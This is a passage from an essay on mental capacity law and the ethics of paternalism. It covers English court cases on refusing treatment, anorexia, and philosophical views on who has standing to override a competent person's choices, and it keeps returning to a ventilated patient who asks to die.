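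MacDonald held that a person who can weigh a fact may decide to give it no weight. He quoted another judge's warning against letting "the tail of welfare" wag "the dog of capacity". He admitted that the case was finely balanced, and said he would have struggled to find the causal link even if C had been unable to weigh her prognosis. He thought the psychiatrists might have been observing a personality disorder, or just a "strong willed, stubborn individual" with unattractive views. He dismissed the hospital's application but stressed that its doctors could keep trying to persuade her. C died within days of the hearing.

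Mental Capacity Law and Policy, a specialist website, calls MacDonald's summary of the legal principles "then-authoritative". The editors at 39 Essex Chambers question one detail, his view that a hospital must show that a patient can neither use nor weigh the information. They think it is enough to show that the patient can't do one of the two, but they don't believe this would have changed the result.

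C's refusal was unwise by most people's standards, but it suited the values she had lived by for decades. The Act did not require her choice to match her values. A woman who had lived for her children and suddenly started talking about her sparkle would have been entitled to the same presumption of capacity, but it would have been harder than in C's case to tell whether her decision came from weighing the facts or from her illness.

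### ER, who said she wanted to live

ER was forty-nine and had had anorexia since her teens. From 2012, she repeatedly went into hospital, put on some weight and soon discharged herself, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Mental Health Trust v ER and An NHS Foundation Trust*. Her kidneys had also failed, and her doctor expected her to live six to twelve months.

*Reasoning and reversibility in capacity law* (Hass, 2022) describes how ER's actions worked against her aims. She said that she had no desire to die and wanted to take steps to avoid dying. But she evaded meals and tricked staff into thinking that she weighed more than she did, and she sometimes justified this with distorted beliefs about her weight. The judge, Mrs Justice Lieven, found her articulate and insightful about her condition, but concluded in 2021 that she couldn't act rationally about treatment for anorexia. Serjeants'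 Inn Chambers reports that ER nevertheless had capacity to decide about her dialysis, which she needed three times a week.

C's refusal served her own ends, while ER's conduct defeated hers. A conflict between means and ends isn't incapacity by itself, though the two cases seem to apply the internal standard in law. Dworkin neglected his seat belt although he wanted to be safe, and nobody would take him to the Court of Protection, which hears these cases. ER, unlike Dworkin, had an illness that plausibly made her unable to do otherwise, and there were years of evidence of its effects. Her case is also weak authority for a general test of means and ends, since all the parties agreed that she lacked capacity. Lieven reached the same view after exploring her own doubts.

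Mental Health Law Online's *A Mental Health Trust v ER* (2021) explains that, although ER lacked capacity, Lieven held that compulsory treatment was against ER's best interests, given her kidney failure and her extreme dislike of psychiatric hospitals and eating disorder units. Lieven thought ER would do better in supported housing, with dialysis, more help and more company.

### Values in anorexia

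Anorexia is hard for capacity law because many patients fully understand the facts. In interviews published in the 2000s by the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues, young women with anorexia reasoned competently about treatment, but some cared more about being thin than about staying alive. The unwise-decision rule protects that priority if it is the woman's own, as it protected C's, but if it comes from the illness, she may be unable to weigh anything against it.

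English courts usually take the second view, and critics think they leave patients no way to show that they have capacity. 39 Essex Chambers, discussing a patient known as AB, describes the effect as a "non-rebuttable presumption" that people with severe anorexia lack capacity to make treatment decisions. The argument is again circular, because if refusing food is a symptom, and the symptom is taken as proof that the patient can't decide about food, no patient could competently refuse it.

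Courts limit the effect of a finding of incapacity by assessing each decision separately. 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024) includes a patient called L who could decide about antibiotics, painkillers and treatment for pressure sores but not about nutrition. The court allowed staff to feed her only if she agreed, but they could use minimal force to give her sugar if her life depended on it. Landmark Chambers discusses a similar question in the case of a woman known as Patricia, which came to court in 2023. It asks whether someone can lack capacity to refuse treatment and still have capacity to instruct lawyers to argue for her refusal.

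Patricia's parents and aunt brought a further application, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) reports the July 2025 judgment. By then she was twenty-five and her body mass index had fallen as low as 7, when a healthy adult's is at least 18.5. The blog's headline point is that anorexia "may render" a patient unable to decide on treatment, which means the diagnosis alone does not settle the question.

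Someone who became ill as a child, as Patricia did, has no healthy adult past in which to look for her true self. The intern can at least ask what Mr. R. valued before his accident. With Patricia, the better evidence would be whether she is glad to have the priority or wishes it would leave her alone. A patient who says "I want to want to eat" has given her doctors a goal of her own to work with. (Doctors can also treat some detained patients for a mental disorder under a separate law, the Mental Health Act 1983, even if they have capacity.)

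### Whether a test can avoid judging values

English judges have long held that competent patients may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, unknown or even non-existent", and they try to keep capacity tests equally neutral about values. Hass argues that the tests can't be neutral, because an assessor deciding whether a patient can use and weigh information has to judge whether the patient's reasoning is sound, meaning that it follows logically from true premises.

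Hass imagines a man who is warned about a speeding lorry but steps in front of it because he believes that such collisions don't hurt people. If the man valued his life, he ought to have believed the warning for that reason. Hass thinks that he ought to have believed it even if he didn't value his life, because relying on true premises is part of reasoning correctly. An assessor who applies this standard therefore prefers one kind of reasoning to another.

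Hass considers the reply that caring about truth is different from telling people how to live. He answers that any standard of reasonable thinking rules out some outcomes, and that courts then enforce the standard against people's wishes. That isn't enough to refute the reply. An eyesight test for pilots, for example, also stops some people from doing what they want, but the examiner doesn't have to judge whether flying is worthwhile.

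One of his cases supports him better. Ms T refused a blood transfusion because she believed that her blood was evil and would make the new blood evil too. The court called this a "misconception of reality" and gave her reason no weight. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood because God forbids it can have full capacity, though no scientific test could confirm either belief. Hass credits the philosopher Neil Levy with observing that courts tolerate unusual views of reality when a person's community shares them. This is partly a matter of evidence, since a belief nobody else holds is more likely to come from illness. But someone still has to decide how strange a private belief can be before it no longer counts as a reason, and medical facts alone won't settle that.

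### Treatment that the patient can undo

If assessors can't avoid value judgements, they can at least make their mistakes easier to correct. Hass points out that a patient treated against his will goes through something he refused and also loses the outcome he wanted. Nobody can undo what he went through, but he can sometimes still bring about the outcome later.

Hass therefore proposes a reversibility standard with two conditions. The treatment must leave the patient able, with reasonable effort, to do later what he is asking for now, and its effects must not be virtually permanent. Antibiotics for a dangerous infection could meet both, while amputating a leg would not. The standard also excludes treatment that might transform the patient into someone with different values. Hass thinks it would steer courts away from easily avoidable, irreversible errors and might reassure frightened patients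 that they can change course.

A patient can return to her original choice later only if somebody will let her. Doctors might feed a woman with anorexia against her wishes today on the ground that she can stop eating once she leaves hospital. If she then stops eating and loses weight, the same doctors may again find that she lacks capacity. Each decision would meet the standard, but together they would prevent her from ever doing what she asked.

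Keeping Mr. R. on the ventilator for another month would be reversible in Hass's sense, because staff could still disconnect it afterwards. But Hass's proposal is about assessing patients who may lack capacity. Dworkin argued in his essay that rational people, knowing that fear or depression can pass, would agree in advance to an enforced waiting period before suicide, though not to an absolute ban. This argument would justify delay even for a competent man, but it relies on what rational people would agree to, and Mr. R. never agreed to a waiting period.

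### Higher standards for riskier choices

Many doctors and ethicists require more decision-making ability when the stakes are higher. On this "sliding scale", which Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended in 1989, a patient who can barely follow an explanation may accept a safe treatment, but she needs a firm grasp of the facts to refuse one that would save her life. This is because wrongly judging her capable would do her little harm in the first case but would lead to her death in the second.

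On this scale, a patient may have capacity to accept dialysis but not to refuse it, even though she understands it equally well either way. Her capacity then depends on her answer, which comes close to inferring incapacity from the choice. Defenders can say that accepting and refusing are different decisions with different consequences. But she faces a single question before she answers, and it is odd that her ability to answer it should depend on what she says. The philosopher Mark Wicclair, an early critic, argued that the standard should depend on how difficult a decision is rather than how dangerous.

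A better way to allow for danger is to ask for more evidence of the same ability. A short conversation may be enough before a course of antibiotics, but a hospital could reasonably want two assessors and a second conversation on another day before disconnecting a ventilator. Feinberg likewise wanted stricter evidence for more alarming choices. Asking for more evidence would delay Mr. R., but it wouldn't require him to reason better than other people do.

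### Refusing for the sake of one goal

In *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021) argue that the usual standard is too demanding for some patients. They describe Mrs. P, a seventy-seven-year-old woman with dementia, kidney disease and several other serious conditions. She has stopped eating and taking her medicines, and repeats that she "just wants to die". She also says she wants no more tubes and wants to go home. She can't explain why she has a catheter in her chest. Her doctors find that she lacks capacity, partly because of the sliding scale, and her daughter agrees to dialysis and a feeding tube. Staff have to sedate and restrain her for both, and she pulls the tube out.

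On the standard account, Mrs. P would have to compare the benefits and risks of every option. Navin and colleagues argue that she could have enough capacity to refuse without making that comparison, if she has an overriding goal that all the treatments obstruct or an overriding objection to some burden that they all involve. Similarly, someone who can't bear to move house can decide to stay without inspecting the houses for sale.

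Navin and colleagues ask for evidence that Mrs. P's goal really is overriding. She could explain this now, have explained it earlier, or have lived in a way that shows it. She must also understand in a general way how grave the consequences are, and her refusal must not come from delusion, mental illness or pressure. Because she has already failed the usual test, Navin and colleagues shift some of the burden of proof to her.

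Their proposal uses a person's deep goals to protect a choice, whereas the intern uses them to question one. The proposal works better for burdens a person can't accept than for goals she wants to achieve. If Mrs. P can't stand tubes, any treatment with a tube is unacceptable. But if her overriding goal is to go home, treatment may be the way to achieve it, since regular dialysis, medicine and feeding would probably get her out of hospital alive. To know whether treatment obstructs that goal, she would have to make the kind of comparison she can't make.

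English law may already allow part of this. In C's case, MacDonald noted that a patient needs to weigh only the salient factors. Mrs. P's ignorance about her catheter might therefore matter less than whether she understands that she will die without treatment.

### What a positive result shows

Even a good test of capacity can mislead when few of the people who take it lack capacity. Suppose a test correctly identifies 80 per cent of people who lack capacity (its sensitivity) and 90 per cent of people who have it (its specificity). If 1,000 people take the test and 50 of them lack capacity, it correctly flags 40 of those 50 but wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 people flagged, or about 30 per cent, lack capacity.

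If 40 per cent of the 1,000 lack capacity, the same test correctly identifies 320 people and wrongly flags 60, so a positive result is right 84 per cent of the time. On its own, this test would satisfy the balance of probabilities only in a group where more than about 11 per cent lack capacity. It would reach the two-thirds in Dworkin's maxim only in a group where more than 20 per cent do.

Real groups differ about as much as these invented ones. Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, pooled earlier studies and found incapacity in 2.8 per cent of healthy older people and 26 per cent of hospital patients on medical wards. A positive result on the imaginary test would be right about 19 per cent of the time in the first group and 74 per cent in the second. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015) reviewed a wider set of studies and found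 average rates of incapacity of 34 per cent in medical settings and 45 per cent in psychiatric ones.

Sessums and colleagues also found that doctors who judged a patient incapable were usually right, but that they recognised only 42 per cent of incapable patients. So on ordinary wards, doctors may miss incapacity more often than they wrongly find it. Many of the patients they miss probably agree to treatment, since nobody has much reason to test their capacity.

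The law presumes capacity however common incapacity is, so a court must start from that presumption even for a patient on a psychiatric ward where nearly half the patients lack capacity. The Act also forbids anyone to establish incapacity merely by pointing to a person's condition. Figures on how many patients lack capacity help to decide how far to trust a test of capacity, but they can't replace the test.

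The circular argument counts the request to die twice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 per cent of newly paralysed patients lack capacity, but 40 per cent of those who ask to die do. Learning that Mr. R. has asked to die should raise an assessor's estimate from 5 to 40 per cent, and a positive result on an independent test should raise it again to 84. But if she marks him as "unable to weigh" because he asked to die, she has learned nothing new, and her estimate should stay at 40 per cent.

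### The challenge from disability rights

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". In its first General Comment, in 2014, the committee that monitors the convention went further than most governments accept. It rejected denying people legal capacity because they fail a test of whether they can understand, use or weigh information. It objected that authorities apply these tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that assessors can't accurately judge the inner workings of another mind. It wanted states to help people decide instead of deciding for them, and to be guided by the best interpretation of a person's will and preferences instead of by their "best interests".

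The Act is open to the charge of discrimination because it requires a causal link between a person's inability to decide and an impairment of the mind or brain. Two men may weigh a decision equally badly, but only the one with such an impairment can lose the right to make it. Removing the link would treat the men equally by exposing both to interference, which the committee is unlikely to have intended. Abolishing the capacity test altogether would protect both, but it would make it harder to justify treating Cowart on his first day in hospital, when he was hallucinating.

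Support would help many patients who now fail a capacity test, and the Act already requires practicable help before anyone finds that they lack capacity. Support helps less when a person's will and preferences conflict. ER wanted to live and also wanted to avoid the meals that would keep her alive. Anyone interpreting her will would have to decide which wish was deeper, and could get it wrong just as someone assessing her capacity could.

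## What gives someone standing to override a choice

A person can know what someone else cares about most and still lack standing, which is the authority to act on that knowledge. This might be true of somebody who had correctly worked out which of ER's wishes was deeper, or of the intern, even if dying now would defeat what Mr. R. cares about most.

Enoch (2023) gives an everyday example in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*. A man is committed to his diet because he wants to stay healthy, go on seeing the people he loves and continue his intellectual projects. Faced with a fancy dessert, he gives in, as he often does. His son knows this and takes the dessert away, and the father protests.

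The son is right that the dessert conflicts with his father's goals. By removing it, he brings his father's life closer to his deep commitments, which serves the value Enoch calls non-alienation. But he also violates his father's sovereignty, because his father no longer has the final say over his own dinner. If only non-alienation mattered, the father would have no grounds for complaint.

Leaving someone the final say may not be enough either. Enoch imagines a man who keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist. To help him, a cafeteria owner puts the bacon below eye level. The man can still easily take it, and he ends up keeping to his commitment, but largely because of where the owner put the bacon. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke. Something is missing from the man's success, though Enoch doesn't claim the owner necessarily did wrong.

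### Whose decision it is

Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account of sovereignty over oneself in *Harm to Self*. He argued that a person who rashly endangers his life must be the one to decide what happens to it, as long as the decision doesn't directly involve other people's interests, because his life "belongs to him and to no one else".

On this view, the present self may also decide for the later one. Arneson, a critic of Feinberg, describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older people tend to regret starting. Under Feinberg's principle, nobody has a right to stop them for the sake of their later selves. Davies would give some weight to what their later selves will value.

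Feinberg compared a sovereign person to a sovereign country. Even if a government bases its economic policy on delusions, its neighbours may not invade to correct it. Arneson replies that the comparison proves more than Feinberg wanted. We respect a country's borders without asking whether it chose its policies calmly and with full information, but Feinberg protects a person's choice only if it is voluntary enough.

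In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006), Stephen Darwall argues that paternalism is mainly a failure of respect rather than misdirected care. People have the authority to demand, within limits, that others let them make their own choices, and a paternalist fails to recognise this authority. Darwall calls reasons that depend on such authority "second-personal", because one person addresses them to another. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you could point out that it hurts, which gives anyone a reason to want him to move. Or you could tell him to get off because it is your foot, and this demand would still be valid if the foot were numb. In the same way, the father can tell his son to put the dessert back without claiming that doing so is good for him.

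Daniel Groll, who described Fatima and her earplugs, asks in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) how a person's will can settle a question. Suppose a friend decides not to lock Fatima in because she would be miserable all evening. He has weighed her will against her hearing and given her will more weight. Groll calls a will that settles the question in this way substantively decisive. If the friend leaves her alone because the decision is hers, he treats her will as structurally decisive and doesn't weigh it against her hearing. Groll thinks that a competent person is entitled to this. If it turned out that Fatima wouldn't much mind being locked in, a friend who was only weighing her misery would have to think again, and might lock her in.

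If Darwall and Groll are right, the intern may use what she knows about Mr. R.'s goals to advise him, but that knowledge doesn't entitle her to refuse him.

### Substituted judgement and distrust

Seana Shiffrin argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that taking over someone else's decision is bad because the paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for his on a matter that is properly his to control. A paternalist can do this without force. Suppose a man keeps asking a friend to help him put up shelves. If she refuses because she thinks he relies too much on other people, rather than because she is busy, she is trying to manage his character and not just her own time.

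Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) that someone acts paternalistically when she tries to benefit a person because she doubts his ability to look after his own interests. The doubt may concern his reasoning, willpower or control of his emotions. Acting on that doubt denies him the status of an equal, since citizens should treat one another as able to run their own lives.

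The father with the dessert is a problem for Quong. The father would readily admit that he has no willpower, so his son hardly insults him by thinking so. He minds losing the final say. Enoch also rejects the idea that paternalism is wrong because of what the paternalist believes about the other person's competence.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, combines substituted judgement with distrust and adds a way to rank intrusions. He divides the ability to choose and act for reasons into three powers:

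- recognition, which is seeing an option as worth considering at all
- discrimination, which is choosing among the options one recognises
- satisfaction, which is carrying out what one has chosen

His example is a woman who has recovered from alcoholism and wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him ignorant of alcohol's attractions by choosing restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during advertisements and driving away friends who drink. This would interfere with recognition. Exaggerating the dangers of alcohol would interfere with discrimination. If he had already decided not to drink, hiding a hard-drinking friend's invitation to go out would interfere only with satisfaction. All three plans rely on deception, so violence can't explain the differences between them.

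Cholbi thinks that interfering with recognition is the worst and interfering with satisfaction the least bad. What the son recognises limits what he can choose, and what he chooses determines what he has to carry out. By controlling his options, his mother would take over more of what makes him the particular person he is. She would also show more distrust, because she would not let him even think about drinking. When she hides the invitation, she accepts his decision and doubts only that he will stick to it. Cholbi uses this ranking to explain why correcting people's ends usually seems worse than correcting their means. He also concludes that anyone who interferes should target the least fundamental power that will achieve their aim.

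The ranking applies only to interference with the same goal. Keeping someone from the church of their choice is worse than keeping them from their favourite brand of pasta, though both interfere with satisfaction. The ranking also leaves out everything else that may be wrong with an act. Tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert interferes with satisfaction, while telling her that the dessert tastes awful interferes with discrimination. Cholbi accepts that tying her up may still be worse overall.

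Mr. R.'s case is hard to classify. Keeping the ventilator on stops him from carrying out a choice he has already made, as the chair does, which sounds like interference with satisfaction. But Cholbi says that hard paternalism interferes with discrimination, because it blocks ends that people have rationally chosen. The intern rejects the aim Mr. R. has announced, whereas the mother who hides the invitation shares her son's aim. The intern could claim that her interference is the less serious kind only if Mr. R.'s real aim were to be with his family, which is what they disagree about.

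### Respecting people who choose badly

People's judgement is often untrustworthy, which is a problem for the view that distrusting it is wrong. Sarah Conly and other defenders of paternalism ask why anyone should pretend that people judge better than they do.

Cholbi replies that respecting people's rational powers is different from having a high opinion of how well they use them. Anyone who can reason can also reason badly, so someone who respected these powers only when they worked perfectly would not be respecting them at all. He compares the paternalist's critic to a judge who may suspect that hearsay is true but must not use it.

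Cholbi also borrows the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", which means refusing to look behind a person's status as a moral agent to grade their abilities. It applies only to people who have a minimum of those abilities, and somebody has to check that they do. For people below that minimum, Cholbi thinks the aim changes from respecting their rational powers to protecting or restoring them.

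The comparison with hearsay helps him only partly. Courts exclude hearsay largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker and jurors may believe it too readily, so the rule may make verdicts more accurate. Ignoring good evidence that a friend is about to ruin himself has no such advantage. The better defence is that people want to live among equals, where nobody has to prove more than minimal good sense to keep control of their own affairs. It is reasonable to accept some bad outcomes for this, but hard to see why anyone should accept every outcome, however terrible. Cholbi accepts that a large enough benefit can justify paternalism, but thinks the benefit must be larger when the interference affects a more fundamental power.

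### When the benefit is large

Arneson calls an absolute right against paternalism "fanaticism". He argues that every right protects some interest, but that respecting the right sometimes protects very little. His right to his property covers even a spare shirt button, and his right not to be shot applies even in the last two seconds of a fall from a skyscraper. A right against paternalism likewise applies to both a seat-belt rule and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice. Arneson thinks the right should give way when interference takes away very little of a person's freedom and saves them from something terrible.

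Arneson tests Feinberg's view on Tom, whom he calls the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost out on a job, a romantic partner, or a rabbit he wanted to adopt from a shelter. He is neither ill nor confused, and he knows he will get over it, but he wants to express his disappointment by killing himself. Feinberg's view implies that Tom has a right to do this. Arneson thinks that everyone has a duty to do something worthwhile with their life, for themselves or for others, and that coercion may be justified when a person fails badly enough in this duty. The duty weakens as life has less to offer, so it wouldn't forbid suicide to escape severe pain that nobody can relieve.

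Even if Tom has this duty, other people may not have standing to enforce it. For example, people ought to be grateful to those who helped them, but nobody may force them to be. Part of Tom's duty is owed to other people, and enforcing that part would not be paternalism. To set this part aside, Arneson imagines Robinson Crusoe, who can benefit only himself, facing Tom's choice. But Crusoe is alone on the island, so there is also nobody who could interfere.

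Tom is still a hard case for Feinberg, because most people would grab him and feel entitled to do so. Some of their confidence may come from doubting the story, since a real young man who wanted to die over a rabbit would probably be ill. Feinberg would let them hold him while someone checked whether he was.

Arneson also objects that a right against paternalism mostly helps people who choose well, who rarely need protection from themselves. People who choose badly, often because of their genes or upbringing, could gain a great deal from such protection, and they tend to be worse off already. He therefore calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". But the people a paternalist law is meant to help may also suffer most from its enforcement. A drug ban might save some users from addiction and send others to prison. So the argument supports some paternalist laws and counts against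 others.

Jason Hanna takes a simpler view in *In Our Best Interest* (2018). He argues that people may intervene in someone's affairs whenever this serves that person's best interest and doesn't wrong anyone else. Interference that humiliates someone or ends a friendship may not be in their interest, so his view permits less than it may seem to. But it no longer treats standing as a separate requirement. If taking the father's dessert would be best for him, a stranger at the next table may take it. Hanna's supporters can say that a stranger would almost always do more harm than good. A believer in sovereignty would object even if the stranger did more good than harm.

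### Whether a person's own good can count for nothing

If a competent person's will settles the matter, as Groll thinks, their welfare is no longer a reason to interfere. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, calls this "invalidation" and uses it to interpret Feinberg. An invalid reason isn't weighed at all, so nothing has to outweigh it.

Invalidating a reason is different from ranking it below others. On Feinberg's view, a woman's liberty invalidates the reason to protect her from herself, but protecting a bystander can outweigh her liberty. When nobody's liberty is at stake, saving her from a serious injury can matter more than saving the bystander from a slight one. No fixed ranking of her liberty, her protection and the bystander's protection gives all three results.

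Grill raises four objections, none of which depends on people being wrong about what is good for them. He begins with a calm, intelligent and well-informed woman who is about to cross a bridge. She has miscalculated its strength, and others who have studied the same facts more carefully are sure it is unsafe. Her choice is very voluntary, so her safety would not count as a reason to stop her.

Feinberg can reply that dangerous choices must be more voluntary than safe ones before they deserve protection. Grill thinks this leads to absurd comparisons. A carefully planned suicide is five times as dangerous as a game of Russian roulette among five people, so the roulette players could be much less clear-headed and still have a right to go ahead. He thinks the value of the freedom matters more. But Feinberg has a better reply because, as Arneson points out, he counts a choice as substantially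 involuntary if it rests on a gross mistake about a relevant fact, as when someone reaches for the salt and picks up poison. The woman believes the bridge will hold, so if it won't, Feinberg can let others stop her, however well she usually reasons.

A stunt performer presents a different problem, because her choice is perfectly voluntary. Her stunt endangers her own health and, slightly, a passer-by. Suppose her freedom to perform weighs 10, the passer-by's safety 8 and her own health 3. (The numbers are invented, but their order is Grill's.) The reasons to stop her add up to 11, so others should stop her. If her own health doesn't count, the total is 8 and she may go ahead. Grill adds that the performer may agree about how strong a reason her health gives others to stop her, and object only that they exaggerate the danger to the passer-by. It seems odd to ignore a reason she accepts.

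Her acceptance may make the difference. If she agrees that other people may count her health against her, she has given up part of her sovereignty, so they don't violate it by doing so. But Grill can't appeal to her agreement if she says that her health is nobody else's business.

The third objection concerns young teenagers. Nearly everyone thinks that a thirteen-year-old's freedom matters, but that adults may weigh it against her own good. Grill asks why they should have to stop when she grows up. Carter's idea gives a partial answer. Adults differ greatly in judgement, so weighing their freedom by their ability would mean grading them, whereas a minimum standard gives everyone who meets it the same authority. But this leaves open where to set the minimum, and some fifteen-year-olds choose more sensibly than their parents.

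Finally, Grill objects that invalidation makes tiny differences matter far too much. Suppose that saving a suicidal woman's life has a weight of 100 and her freedom a weight of 10. If her choice falls just below the threshold for being voluntary enough, the case for stopping her is overwhelming. If she learns one more minor fact and passes the threshold, the 100 no longer counts and stopping her is clearly wrong. The law draws sharp lines like this because people need rules they can follow, but Grill is asking what is right in principle.

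This is the hardest of the four to answer if a person's good must count either fully or not at all. A defender of sovereignty could instead let it count for less as the choice becomes more voluntary. That would remove the jump, but a competent person's will would no longer settle the matter. Sovereignty would be a strong reason against interfering that a great enough benefit could outweigh. The benefit needed may then depend on who is interfering and their connection to the person.

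### Consent given in advance

No one has better standing to override a person's choice than someone that person has authorised to do so. In a Ulysses contract, a person authorises others to overrule them later. These contracts are mainly for people with illnesses such as bipolar disorder, who may know that during a manic episode they will refuse help they want now. Cholbi thinks that using force under such a contract isn't paternalistic, because the person used their own judgement to authorise it.

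In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written comments from 565 people with the condition and found that 82 per cent favoured the directives. Most supporters explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

A contract lets others override only the choices it covers. If a woman has asked her doctor to admit her to hospital when she stops sleeping and starts giving her money away, he can't use the agreement to stop her from getting divorced. Someone also has to decide whether this has happened, and she will probably deny it. A good contract therefore describes the warning signs and names the person who will judge them, and Mr. R.'s old remark to his wife did neither.

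It is less clear whether a contract can bind someone who is still competent. Feinberg thought that sovereign people may limit their own future choices. Ronald Dworkin, however, thought that a competent Jehovah's Witness could cancel his earlier refusal of blood. In Britain, a gambler can use the GAMSTOP scheme to block himself from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and he can't lift the block during the period he has chosen. Few people would say that the websites wrong him by refusing his bets a week later, even if he is sober and competent. But refusing a man's bets requires much less authority than locking him in a ward.

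### Doctors, guardians and relatives

A role can make someone responsible for a person without including the authority to override that person's choices. A doctor may assess whether her patient has the capacity to decide, insist on explaining his prognosis, and decline to give a treatment she thinks will harm him. But while he is competent, she needs his consent to treat him, and he can withdraw it.

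An English case very like Mr. R.'s shows where her authority ends. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a woman of forty-three, paralysed from the neck down after bleeding in her spinal cord, asked her doctors to switch off the ventilator she depended on. They had looked after her for about a year and could not bring themselves to do it, so they offered to reduce the machine's support gradually instead. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, found that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital was treating her unlawfully, and awarded her £100 in damages. Doctors at another hospital then switched off the ventilator. Her original doctors did not have to do this themselves, but their objection gave them no right to keep the machine running.

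Guardians have more power, but only over decisions the person can't make, and only because a court or statute gives it to them.

Close relationships give people standing less formally. Cholbi accepts that marriage, parenthood and professional roles can make the boundaries between people more flexible. A wife may raise subjects that a stranger may not, ask again after a refusal, and be angry about the answer. Couples also develop unwritten permissions. A man who has often said "don't let me buy another guitar" has little reason to complain if his wife reminds him in the shop. If he insists that this time he really wants one, she may argue with him, but she may not cancel his bank card.

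Being close to someone can also make interference worse. Enoch describes a person who brings up holiday plans only after a good dinner, because his partner is then more likely to give way. He can do this because he knows her so well. Even if she would enjoy his choice of holiday more than her own, a relationship in which they settled nearly everything this way would fall far short of respecting her autonomy. Relatives usually have interests of their own too. Mr. R.'s wife would lose her husband, and he has good reason to consider her grief, but her grief doesn't give her authority to decide what is good for him.

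### Knowing better

Expertise is another possible source of standing. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, asks who is entitled to interfere with someone's thinking, without consulting them, to improve what they know or understand. A judge does this when she withholds a defendant's criminal record from jurors so they won't become biased against him.

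Croce argues that expertise is neither enough nor necessary to give someone this standing. In one of his examples, a student is working through an old problem because he wants to understand it fully, and Professor Everyt Solved, a great mathematician, tells him the solution. Her expertise doesn't justify this, because she hasn't considered what he needs. In another, Emma is recruiting staff with Frank, who has become biased against female applicants. She is no more of an expert than he is, but she has noticed the bias, so she removes the names from the CVs before he reads them and reveals who the applicants are once he has chosen.

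In Croce's view, a good interferer must be better placed to judge the matter than the other person, though this may mean only that she lacks his bias. She must use her abilities competently, including sensitivity to his needs, and must not be right by luck. Suppose a patient doesn't want to know his test results, but his doctor thinks knowing will help him, so she tells him he is healthy. If someone has switched his results with another patient's, and both happen to be fine, she is right only by luck. A good interferer also considers side effects. If Frank is so suspicious of his colleagues that he would never trust Emma again after she removed the names from the CVs, she should leave them on.

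Someone could meet all these conditions and still lack the standing to interfere. Emma shares responsibility for the hiring, so she already has a say in how Frank does it, and his bias harms the applicants as well as his own judgement. Even if she were equally perceptive about which novels he should read, she would not be entitled to replace the ones he chose.

The intern's expertise lets her correct Mr. R. if he thinks that people on ventilators can never go home. But it gives her no special knowledge of whether being at home would make life on a ventilator worth living for him.

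### Public authority and Raz's test

Governments claim authority over millions of people who never individually agreed to it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for such claims. Normally, someone has authority over another person if that person would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directives should be based on those reasons, and the person should follow the directives instead of weighing the reasons again.

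Suppose a man wiring his own kitchen would do it safely 70% of the time on his own judgment, but 95% of the time if he followed the official rules. He doesn't want his house to burn down, so his own goals give him reason to follow them. If he followed only the rules that made sense to him, he would probably make some of the mistakes the rules prevent. A qualified electrician might do just as well without them. Raz accepts that authority can vary between people in this way, and suggests that a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety.

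Raz did not think that all reasons depend on a person's goals, but someone who does can use the same test. It could give the intern authority over Mr. R. if he would live up to his own values better by obeying her, but she would have to be more reliable about those values than he is, and even close relatives often get patients' wishes wrong. In later work Raz added an independence condition, which requires that deciding correctly be more important than deciding for oneself. Wiring a kitchen meets this condition, but deciding whether to live on a ventilator seems much more like choosing a husband, which does not.

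Darwall objected in 2010 that passing Raz's test isn't enough for authority, because someone whose directives you would do well to follow may still have no right to demand that you follow them. You might retire richer if you always obeyed your cousin the accountant, but you wouldn't wrong her by ignoring her. Unlike the cousin, members of a democratic legislature are subject to the rules they make, and voters can remove them. This gives people some reason to accept the legislature's demands, as well as a reason to take its advice.

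Public authority is therefore best suited to general rules about matters such as wiring, seat belts and the safety of medicines. Even these rules can go wrong. Arneson notes that laws can't make fine distinctions, and that lawmakers have to allow for corrupt or incompetent enforcement. Croce thinks that an institution can be a good interferer only if the people who design its procedures are sensitive to the needs of those affected, which gets harder as more people are affected.

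A legislature could pass a law requiring every hospital to wait a month before withdrawing life support at a patient's request. The law would force some patients to endure a month of treatment they had competently refused, but it would leave the final decision with them, so Raz's independence condition would count against it less than against a ban. Under such a law, the intern could make Mr. R. wait. Her authority would come from the law, so she would have it even if she were wrong about what he really values.

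## Choosing between deferring, persuading and overriding

A law requiring hospitals to wait a month would give the intern authority to delay Mr. R.'s death. Without such a law, she can still do much short of refusing him, and most of it requires less authority and evidence than refusing would.

### From informing to preventing

| Response | What the intern might do | What she needs first |
|---|---|---|
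| Inform | Tell Mr. R. that most people with severe spinal injuries later say they are glad to be alive | A true and relevant fact that he may not know |
| Ask | Ask why he wants to die now and what he would miss | Some sign that his request may conflict with his goals |
| Argue | Point out that if he dies this week he will miss his son's wedding | A goal he still holds, and a conflict she can describe to him |
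| Delay | Keep the ventilator on for two more weeks | Signs that he is still deciding, a reason to think time will help, and authority to make him wait |
| Decline to help | Refuse to disconnect the ventilator herself | An honest objection of her own, and someone else who can do it |
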